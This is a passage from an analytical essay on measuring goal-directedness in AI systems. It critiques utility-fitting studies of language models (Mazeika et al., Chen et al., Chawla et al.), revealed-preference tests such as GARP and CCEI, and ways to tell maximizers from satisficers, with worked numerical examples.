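Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the maximizer some competition. A "device", in their terms, is a system best described by a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An "agent" is a system best described by a goal. They begin with even odds between the two and ask how well each hypothesis predicts the system's recorded actions. If M_g is the average probability that the possible agents give to the record, and M_d is the same for the possible devices, then:

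P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. The possible agents each headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The possible devices reacted only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

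A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was classified as a device with a probability of 0.92, although neither hypothesis had predicted its movement well. The two probabilities have to add up to 1, so a system that is neither an agent nor a device is assigned to whichever description fits less badly. A satisficer would also have to be classified as one or the other.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device hypothesis easily beats the agent hypothesis if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but easily loses to it if agents may change goals. Orseau and colleagues counted each change of goal against the agent hypothesis, so that it couldn't explain every movement with a new goal. The result still depends on whether the observer is willing to call something that changes goals an agent.

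They acknowledge this, describing the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. They also don't claim that an agent must plan. One of their examples is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of this part than a list of its numerical weights. A verdict of "agent" therefore means that the agent description is more concise, and it can be correct even when no maximizing process exists.

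### Later work on language models

All these measures have trouble distinguishing a system that isn't pursuing a goal from one that can't reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, addresses this by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. The researchers infer those abilities from subtasks and compare the model's behaviour on the whole task with the best those abilities would allow. A model that knows how to average repeated measurements but stops after two would score badly, while one that never learned to average wouldn't be penalised for that. However, the researchers supply the goal, so the score measures how hard a model works at an assigned task, not whether one utility function would cover the rest of its behaviour.

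Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. The share of optimal moves fell as the mazes grew larger and had more walls, which by itself could look like a weakening goal. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the model's activations, and recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the exit. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is wrong in the actual maze may therefore be reasonable given what the model has represented, and a score computed from behaviour alone can't account for that.

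Some of the errors had a pattern. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze that had no door, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67 percent of the time. Describing the model as a noisy maximizer with utility only for reaching the exit would treat the detours as random errors. Adding utility for keys would improve the fit whether the model has a goal of collecting keys or merely reacts to seeing one.

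## Fitting utility functions to language models' choices

Researchers can fit a utility function to a language model by asking it which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems, and that more capable models have more coherent ones.

### From answers to utilities

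The outcomes are short sentences such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt lists two of them as observations about the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, which doesn't allow answers such as "neither" or "it depends".

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times in each order and recorded the share of the twenty answers that went to each outcome, to allow for randomness and for a tendency to favour one position.

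Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about at this rate. The researchers began with random pairs, using each outcome twice, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500, favouring pairs whose outcomes had close utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. They ended with 8,965 pairs, about 7 percent of the total.

They fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each option a normally distributed utility and derives choice probabilities from the differences. Each outcome has a mean μ and a variance σ². The language model supposedly draws a fresh utility for both outcomes every time it answers, and picks the higher. The probability that it chooses x over y is then:

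P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a coffee mug has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 1 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the predicted probability that the language model chooses the kayak is Φ(1) = 0.84. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the probability would be Φ(0.5) = 0.69. The fitting procedure adjusts 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the recorded shares.

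Mazeika and colleagues tested how well the fitted utilities generalize on random pairs that they had kept out of the fitting. Their main score, "utility model accuracy", is the share of these pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the outcome that the language model chose more often. The formula always gives the higher probability to the outcome with the higher mean, whatever the variances, so accuracy tests whether one ranking of the outcomes matches the model's majority choices. A pair that split 11 to 9 counts as much as one that split 20 to 0. The score also depends on how easy the listed outcomes are to rank. They include a kayak and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and almost any sensible ranking will put the strike lower.

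### Completeness and transitivity

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 23 chat models, although their appendix lists 33. They measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, so the trends they describe as "with scale" are trends with MMLU score. They also fitted utilities to a simulated respondent that answered by flipping a coin.

| Property | What they measured | GPT-4o | Coin flips | Correlation with exam score |
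|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Average share of answers that went to the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% | 0.87 |
| Transitivity | Probability that three outcomes form a cycle (correlation uses its logarithm) | 2.5% | 33% | −0.79 |
| Fit of a utility function | Accuracy on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% | 0.76 |
| Expected utility, odds stated | Average error in predicting a lottery's utility | not given | not given | −0.87 |
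| Expected utility, odds implied | The same | not given | not given | −0.68 |

The completeness score measures decisiveness. An agent indifferent between all outcomes would have complete preferences, but it might answer at random and score no higher than the 59 percent baseline, which is the average share of the more common side in twenty coin flips (11.8 of 20). Mazeika and colleagues call their measure a proxy and acknowledge that a decisive model's preferences could still be a random jumble. The forced choice also prevents the model from leaving a pair unranked.

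To test transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the model's preferences formed a cycle. They report that the probability falls below 1 percent in the largest models. This can't be true of GPT-4o, one of the most capable models they tested, because the logarithm they give for it, −1.61, corresponds to 2.5 percent. Their figure for coin flips is also odd, because only two of the eight possible combinations of choices across three pairs form a cycle, so the probability would be 25 percent if there were no ties. Despite these discrepancies, cycles are far rarer in GPT-4o's answers than in random ones.

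An accuracy of 92 percent also rules out choosing at random. The trend is less conclusive, since models with higher exam scores may misread fewer questions.

### Expected utility

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to calculate expected utility, which also depends on how far apart their utilities are. The observer in the $40 and coin toss example found these distances by changing the odds. Mazeika and colleagues inferred them from how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another. If the variances are equal, the distance is greater when the model chooses the better outcome 84 percent of the time than when it chooses it 69 percent of the time.

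They then asked the model about lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome. If $100 has a utility of 0.4 and nothing has a utility of −0.8, the lottery should have a utility of −0.2, the average of the two. If the fitted value is 0.1, the error is 0.3. As models' exam scores rose, the average error fell from roughly 1.0 to roughly 0.3, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3.

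Other lotteries had no stated odds. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by how likely each is. Models with higher exam scores again tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was weaker. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't just plug stated probabilities into a formula.

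These are harder tests than predicting held-out choices, because a model could rank outcomes perfectly consistently and still value lotteries by some rule other than averaging the utilities of their prizes. The falling error shows that stronger models come closer to averaging, but another rule, such as giving extra weight to a lottery's worst prize, might describe them just as well or better.

The method also works only if the agent's choices are somewhat inconsistent. A maximizer that never made mistakes would choose the better outcome every time, however small the difference. Its choices between ordinary outcomes would show how it ranked them but not how far apart they were in utility, so the fitted distances would depend on how the researchers had set up the fitting.

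### What Mazeika and colleagues conclude

Mazeika and colleagues' most direct conclusion is that, as models become more capable, a utility function provides "an increasingly accurate global explanation of the model's preferences". For the outcomes they tested, this supports two of the four things people may mean by calling a system a coherent maximizer: that a utility function can represent the system's choices, and that the fit improves with capability.

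They go further when they say that models "increasingly exhibit the hallmarks of expected utility maximizers". This claim depends on the lottery results and on separate experiments on instrumental values and free-form answers. Averaging the utilities of prizes is a hallmark of an expected-utility maximizer, but it doesn't prove that a maximizing process produces the choices. They also trained probes that could predict the fitted utilities from the internal activations of larger models, which is a different kind of evidence from the fit itself.

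The paper's claims about goals vary in strength. One caption cautiously describes the utilities as "potentially leading to emergent goal-directed behavior". But a diagram near the start lists among the findings that utility maximization shapes AI outputs and that AIs are acquiring their own goals and values. The February 2025 preprint concluded that the results suggest "the emergence of genuine internal utilities", but the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year dropped "genuine".

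They tested models' attitudes to power separately rather than inferring power-seeking from a good fit. An appendix to the conference version presents utility functions as a way to test the claim that a model's answers are consistent with some coherent ranking, and to reject it when they aren't.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is a cause. This makes the good fit harder to interpret, because a model that had learned which outcomes people usually welcome would rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike, perhaps consistently, whether or not it had any goals. They argue that utilities have far more structure than simple biases and can support maximizing behaviour. They may be right, but a separate test is needed to show whether a model acts on its ranking.

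### Forced choice and robustness

One objection is that forced choices create preferences where none exist. When Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of two outcomes, some models kept choosing the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it stood for. This was rarer in larger models but didn't disappear. In a sample of pairs where neither outcome was a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

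They argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to pick something. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. But it consistently took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian model can represent with two equal means. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities much more accurate on held-out pairs.

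The example shows that a model can have a fixed habit of choosing "A" and still make choices that respond to the outcomes. The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence for indifference, because averaging would remove a bias toward one letter whatever its cause. It is also unclear whether a 50–50 split means that the model is indifferent or that it has no ranking at all.

The researchers also tested whether the utilities depend on superficial features of the prompt. They asked the questions in seven languages, added typos, changed the wording, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed questions after long excerpts from software projects. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities from different versions of the prompts correlated strongly, while randomly generated utilities did not. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also made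 almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99.

These results make it unlikely that the ranking is an artifact of one prompt. However, a correlation stays the same if the distances between outcomes all double or halve, so it is weaker evidence of how strong the preferences are. The utilities also change when the model plays a role. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

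Another limitation is that the prompt doesn't specify what the world is like before the news arrives. As Mazeika and colleagues point out, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to "cancer has been cured". They saw little distortion from this in practice, but it means different models' utilities are not perfectly comparable.

### Later studies

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same method on 28 combinations of a model and a subject area, as a check before testing whether the preferences affect how well models perform tasks. All 28 fits predicted more than 85 percent of held-out choices correctly.

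Other researchers have changed parts of the procedure. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, each asked ten times, so there was no need to select pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a simpler Thurstonian model, fitted to 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, in which every item has the same variance. Two items whose means differ by one standard deviation therefore always have a predicted split of 76 to 24, and the model can't explain erratic choices about one item by giving it a larger variance.

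*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports separate utility fits for a model's default assistant and six other personas, including an "evil" one and a "slacker". The correlations between the personas' utilities were mostly weak and never exceeded 0.51. A good fit may therefore describe only the persona that answered the questions.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) provide the main evidence against a single ranking in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items. Two tasks were factual, such as judging which of two cities has more people. In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model compared every pair of items in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

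Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations were larger than a single ranking with random noise could explain. In the runaway-car task, GPT-OSS-20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

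Chawla and colleagues suggest that such cycles arise because a language model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. A statistical model with several rankings often, but not always, predicted the choices better than one with a single ranking. When fitted to the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, the statistical model with several rankings put practically all its weight on one of them in every task except the jokes.

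These findings are compatible with high accuracy. If a fitted ranking predicts 92 percent of held-out pairs correctly, the accuracy score doesn't show whether the errors on the other 8 percent are random or follow a pattern.

Not all Thurstonian models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, although Chawla and colleagues say they do. The condition holds when every option has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 4, 0.8 and 0.6. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 84 percent of the time, but A over C only 69 percent of the time. This violates the condition even though there is a single ranking. Unequal variances cannot explain a true cycle like the one involving the athlete, because the formula always predicts that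 the model will choose the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time.

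## Checking where a measure assumes what it is meant to test

People who build a utility-fitted measure must decide how the system may answer, what its goals may be about, what counts as a mistake, what to compare the maximizer with, and what to call a system that scores well. Any of these decisions can favour maximization before the system makes any choices. An auditor can check them in order, asking of each whether a different kind of system would have got a different result.

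### Five places where maximization can enter

A test's answer format limits what anyone can observe. A forced choice, such as Mazeika and colleagues', cannot record "neither", so it will miss unranked options. *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* (Franklin, 2015) describes a similar problem in particle physics. When physicists at Fermilab, an American laboratory, planned a neutrino experiment called E1A, they meant to record a collision only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. This design would have missed "neutral currents", in which the neutrino comes out again and no muon appears. Physicists generally assumed at the time that neutral currents did not exist. Theorists then told the experimenters that a new theory predicted them, the experimenters changed the design, and E1A became one of the experiments that discovered them.

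The range of options on offer can have a similar effect. According to *Learning What to Want*, a paper on how people learn preferences from context, economists who model choices between separate options assume that every option is always available. The paper's theory predicts that context-sensitive learners will choose consistently when this is true, given two assumptions about their past experience. If so, experiments that always offer every option would find stable preferences even in people whose preferences depend on what they have been offered before.

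An auditor should next check the variables and the permitted utility functions, because they determine what can count as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect its goal only through an intermediate variable, its MEG score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the goal. For example, if a tree-planting system can affect the number of trees only through the amount of land it acquires, it will score at least as high for land as for trees. A researcher looking for signs of a distant goal can therefore measure effects on tomorrow instead of next year. But a researcher who measured only land could get a high score whether the system's goal was ever more land or just enough for a hundred trees.

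The error model can also hide a rival account by treating deliberate behaviour as a mistake. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for a piece of cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A score based on movement toward the cheese would count the bluff as an error.

Suppose a purchasing program chooses among three suppliers, worth 10, 9 and 0 to the company, and the third has no licence. The program rejects unlicensed suppliers and picks one of the others at random, without comparing what they are worth. The noisy maximizer that best predicts this gives the three suppliers probabilities of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, so purchases from the second supplier count as errors. The program's MEG score is 0.37 per choice. A model that contained the program's actual rule would score 0.41 on the same scale. The difference,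 0.03 before rounding, is small, but if a researcher compared the two models over a hundred choices, it would typically produce odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the rule. If the researcher fits the utilities too, the difference disappears, because a maximizer that values the first two suppliers equally and breaks ties at random chooses exactly as the program does.

The choice of comparison hypothesis therefore matters. MEG subtracts the score of uniform random choice, so a high value is evidence against randomness. Evidence against a satisficer would require subtracting a satisficer's score instead. Subtracting the licence rule's score from the purchasing program's lowers the value from 0.37 to −0.03. Xu and Rivera also compare policies with random ones, and Mazeika and colleagues use a simulated respondent that flips coins. Orseau and colleagues set a harder test by comparing explanations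 of behaviour as an agent's with explanations of it as a device's.

The last place to check is the sentence that explains what the score means. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality* reports an experiment in which women chose between bundles of milk and cookies. The paper first describes consistent choices as compatible with the idea that a person is trying to maximize something. A few sentences later, it says that further analysis can determine "exactly what it is they are trying to maximize (consciously or not)". The experiment tested only whether the women's choices were consistent, but the later wording assumes that they were trying to maximize something.

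*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* is a more careful example. The worm has 302 neurons, and its choices between two foods passed economists' standard test of consistency. The researchers concluded that the worms chose "as if" they were maximizing utility. They averaged the choices over all trials before testing them, so even this conclusion need not hold for any individual worm.

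### How much a high score should count

A score is evidence for maximization over a rival account only if it is more probable when the system is a maximizer than when the rival account is true. Statisticians call the ratio of these probabilities a likelihood ratio.

In the earlier case, a high score has a probability of 0.95 for a maximizer and 0.90 for a rival. If we add a random chooser with a probability of 0.05, the likelihood ratio for the maximizer is 0.95/0.05 = 19 against the random chooser, but still only about 1.06 against the rival. A researcher who initially thought all three equally likely would, after a high score, assign 50 percent to the maximizer, 47 percent to the rival and 3 percent to the random chooser. The researcher could correctly report strong evidence that the system's choices are not random, but would still have almost no idea whether it is a maximizer.

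Repeating the test would help very slowly. It would take 55 independent high scores in a row to count as strongly against the rival as one high score counts against random choice, and the scores wouldn't be independent if the researcher kept asking the same questions. A low score would be more informative. It has a probability of 0.05 for the maximizer and 0.10 for the rival, so it would halve the odds of the maximizer against the rival, but neither system would produce one often.

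These probabilities are invented. In a real test, a researcher can estimate the probability for random choice by simulating random answers. To estimate it for a rival, someone has to describe the rival precisely enough to simulate it. If a satisficer's score depends heavily on its aspiration level, for example, the researcher should report a range of likelihood ratios. Without a precise description of the rival, the researcher cannot calculate a likelihood ratio against it, and a high score supports only the claim that the system is not choosing at random.

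### How economists measure discriminating power

Economists can test utility maximization without guessing the utility function. A shopper divides a budget between goods at several different sets of prices. If the shopper buys one basket when another is affordable, the experimenter infers that the shopper likes the first at least as much, and strictly more if the other is cheaper. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that these rankings never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

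Say apples cost $1 and oranges $2 on Monday, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four oranges. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she spends $10 on four apples and two oranges. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $8, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other, which violates GARP.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of such choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function accounts for all of them. A well-behaved function is continuous, always assigns more utility to more of a good, and is concave, which roughly means that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that this makes the test exhaustive. If a system passes, no further analysis of the same choices can show that it failed to maximize utility. But the theorem establishes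 only that a suitable function exists. Usually many do, and the system may not have used any of them.

Few shoppers are perfectly consistent, so economists also measure how inconsistent they are. To compute the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), they shrink all the budgets to the same fraction of their original size when working out what the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction that leaves no contradiction. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The fruit shopper scores 0.8, because on any budget below $8 she couldn't have afforded the other day's basket.

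Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a basket would have cost exactly as much as the shopper had to spend. He proves that this has zero probability if the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions, the shopper spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. One alternative is to measure how much money an adversary could extract from the shopper by exploiting inconsistent choices, but such measures can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

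A perfect score also means little if the budgets made failure unlikely. If a shopper has $10 on Monday and $100 on Tuesday, prices stay the same, and she spends all the money, she cannot violate GARP. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating shoppers who pick a random point on every budget line and counting how many violate GARP. The more that do, the more power the test has.

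Reinhard Selten's index takes the share of subjects who pass a test and subtracts the share of all possible choices that would pass it. If 90 percent of subjects pass a test that 85 percent of possible choices would pass, the index is only 0.05. If 90 percent pass but only 1 percent of possible choices would, the index is 0.89. The claim that everyone maximizes something gets 1 − 1 = 0, because it is compatible with any choices.

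Both methods compare the data with everything a subject might have done, so a test can have high power against random choice but no power against a particular rival explanation.

### The GPT-3.5 budget experiments

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at varying prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers did 100 runs for each pair of goods and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

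| Choice | Runs with no violation, of 100 | Average CCEI | CCEI with prices reworded | CCEI with 11 fixed options | People's CCEI, original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.985 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.963 |

In the original task, the model was more consistent than the human subjects. The test also had high power against random choice, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. A perfect maximizer would always pass, so a pass multiplies by 1,000 the odds that the subject is a perfect maximizer rather than a random chooser. Selten's index is about 0.95 for risk and 0.81 for the social choices.

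Chen and colleagues also considered other explanations, such as the model putting all its points on one good or otherwise clustering its choices. They checked whether it bought less of a good when the relative price rose, and it did so very reliably, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.99.

A rule of thumb could explain these results just as well. The prompt stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". Suppose the model divided its points in proportion to those numbers. If a point bought 3 units of the first good or 1 unit of the second, it would spend 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. The rule doesn't involve comparing baskets, but it produces exactly the choices of someone maximizing √x + √y, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods. Those choices satisfy GARP at any prices, so a pass is equally likely from the rule and from a perfect maximizer, which makes the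 likelihood ratio 1.

The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the model's choices are surprisingly close to this rule. They have two parameters, a weight on one of the goods and a curvature, and the rule corresponds to 0.5 for both. Across the four kinds of choice, the estimated weights ranged from 0.501 to 0.512 and the curvatures from 0.466 to 0.520. The human subjects' curvatures ranged from 0.330 to 0.981. A rule that depends only on the numbers in the prompt would produce similar estimates for all four kinds of choice. It would be odd for a system to have nearly the same preferences about meat and tomatoes as about money for itself and a stranger. These estimates do not prove that the model followed the rule, and the model's choices did violate GARP in some runs.

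When Chen and colleagues restated the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit", the model's consistency fell in all four kinds of choice, and by much more than people's did. The model also largely stopped responding to prices in the normal way, and in the social choices it tended to buy relatively more of whatever became relatively more expensive. A maximizer that understood the new wording should have chosen as before, but one that misread it might not have. The result therefore counts against a stable preference over the goods only to the extent that the model understood the new wording. The researchers had confirmed that it understood the original instructions.

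Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training data, such as "50-50 split". This cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who always spends half the budget on each good satisfies GARP (their choices maximize the product of the two quantities). If such phrases are responsible, the model must have switched between them or applied them erratically.

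The instructions are also a problem. The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and find the solutions it liked "most", and when they gave it 11 fixed options, they asked for its "best option". A system that normally accepts anything good enough would have had to behave differently to comply.

Andrews also cautions that these results come from tests with only two goods and relatively few budgets. He thinks GARP would be more demanding in richer settings, which are easy to create for a language model. GARP also concerns utility in general, so passing it with risky assets does not make a system an *expected*-utility maximizer. A stricter condition, due to Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, holds if and only if one set of beliefs and one concave utility function for money account for all of a system's choices between portfolios. Andrews knows of no test of this condition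 on language models. He also considers the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' findings contested, because later stress tests revealed substantial incoherence.

Andrews proposes using violations of these conditions to evaluate and train AI systems. He recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch, because it isn't clear that choices made in different roles should agree. This makes sense for his purpose, but a system with a different set of habits for each role could pass every batch. If developers trained a model by penalizing GARP violations, it would probably pass later tests whatever process produced its choices, so passing would be poor evidence that capable systems become maximizers on their own. Andrews also points out that a model could satisfy every condition and still have terrible goals.

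### Whether a theory-laden measure can test its theory

All these measures rely on the theory of maximization, so someone might conclude that none of them can test it. Philosophers of science have long discussed this kind of problem. The blog post *Disambiguating the theory dependence of observation thesis* describes how the philosopher Harold Brown separated six claims that are often all called the theory dependence of observation. One is that theories influence what we perceive, and another is that scientists ignore evidence against theories they like. The claim relevant here is that observations made to evaluate a theory presuppose it in a way that rules out an objective test.

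*Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory* (Franklin, Anderson and colleagues, 1989) examines whether an observation that relies on a theory can test that theory, and Brown (1993) answers that it can in *A Theory-Laden Observation Can Test The Theory*. In his later summary of the 1989 paper, Franklin says there is no problem if the instrument relies on a different theory from the one under test. Sometimes the two theories are the same, as when someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. Even then, he argues, the experimenter can use the thermometer after calibrating it against an instrument that works differently, such as one that measures the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume.

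Using a utility-fitted measure to test whether a system is a maximizer raises the same problem as the mercury thermometer. The result can still count against the claim, since a model's choices might fit no utility function well. Franklin gives a similar example from physics, where experimenters described their measurements of radiation from hot bodies in the language of classical physics and got results that contradicted it. But this shows only that the claim could fail the test. If a rival account would fit the choices equally well, researchers need a further check like the gas thermometer, for example a prediction about new behaviour on which the two accounts disagree.

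An instrument is harder to calibrate when there is no trustworthy standard to compare it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* cites the philosopher Hasok Chang for the view that all observational evidence relies on theory, even when the observer has never thought about it. Chang's history of temperature describes how physicists made progress anyway. In the 1840s Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air thermometers.

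Researchers can apply Regnault's check to fitted utilities without settling what a preference is. GPT-3.5 did badly on it, giving very different results for two descriptions of the same budgets. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities did better, correlating strongly across languages and wordings. Such agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because a system that follows a simple rule may also give the same answers in every language. *A new role for data in the philosophy of science* suggests a stronger standard, that scientists are fully entitled to a conclusion when people who began with different theories converge on it as the experiments proceed. Here, researchers who began with a satisficer model would have to end up agreeing with those who began with a maximizer model.

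Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this would reveal an objective property. On Dennett's view, which underlies MEG, several accounts of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They add that people who look for intentional behaviour will always find some.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realize the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognize it. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, though. It used raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues found information about a maze in a model's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that their classifiers may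 have been unsuited to the job.

Their argument is strongest when two accounts predict the same behaviour everywhere. There may then be no fact about which goal the system "really" has, or at least none that a behavioural test could discover. But many rival accounts make different predictions, and people can test these without agreeing on what the words mean. Franklin gives an example from physics, where some philosophers argued that no experiment could decide between Newton's and Einstein's theories because their followers mean different things by "mass". If one ball hits an identical ball at rest and no energy is lost, Newton's theory predicts that the balls will move apart at an angle of 90 degrees, and Einstein's predicts a smaller angle. Both sides agree on how to measure an angle, and when physicists did the experiment with protons, the angle was less than 90 degrees.

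Similarly, a person who thinks goals are only a manner of speaking can still check whether a house seller keeps looking for buyers after a firm offer of $16,000. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

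## Telling maximizers from satisficers

A satisficer can score as high as a perfect maximizer on a utility-fitted measure. Suppose four options are worth 0, 6, 7 and 10, and a satisficer accepts anything worth at least 6. One such agent might choose each of the three acceptable options equally often, while another might always take the 6 because it meets that one first. The table compares the MEG scores of these two satisficers with that of an agent that always takes the 10.

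| What the agent does | Score with payoff as utility | Score with a fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses evenly among 6, 7 and 10 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Always takes the 6 | 0.002 | 1.39 |
| Always takes the 10 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

If the researcher uses payoffs as utilities, the noisy maximizer that best predicts the even chooser gives the four options probabilities of 0.07, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.46. The probabilities for 0 and 10 are too high. A fitted utility function can instead give 6, 7 and 10 the same utility and 0 a much lower one. The predicted probabilities then match the agent's exactly, and the score is ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29. No utility function can score higher, because the agent picks evenly among the three options it accepts. The fitted function reaches this maximum because it encodes the agent's acceptance threshold.

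The agent that always takes the 6 does barely better than random choice, which has an average payoff of 5.75, so it scores only 0.002 when payoff is used as utility. With a fitted utility function it scores ln 4 = 1.39, the maximum for one choice among four options, because any function that makes 6 the best outcome predicts every choice. Using payoffs as utilities separates this agent from the one that takes the 10, but only if the researcher knows that a maximizer would want payoff here. A maximizer with some other goal, best served by the option with a payoff of 6, would get the same two scores.

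Keeping the system's actions out of the target, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, doesn't help here. Each option has its own payoff, so a utility function over payoffs can single out any action. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative, but "6 is best" and "anything from 6 up is equally good" are both simple.

Shuffling the options breaks the link between action and payoff. If the satisficer goes through a randomly ordered list and takes the first acceptable option, it will take the 6, the 7 and the 10 equally often. Its fitted score drops from 1.39 to 0.29, while the agent that always takes the 10 still scores 1.39. This works only if the researcher leaves list position out of the target, because a function that gives 1 for an acceptable payoff and subtracts 0.1 for each place down the list would again predict the satisficer perfectly. *Vertical tacit collusion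 in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses a function of this kind to simulate AI shopping agents. The product at the top of the list gets a bonus of 1.30, while differences in quality and price are worth only about 0.15. This may describe the agents' choices well, but it turns an order effect into an apparent preference.

### Is a satisficer a maximizer after all?

One reply is that a satisficer maximizes a step-shaped utility function. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents Simon's aspiration level this way, with a utility of 1 above the level and 0 otherwise.

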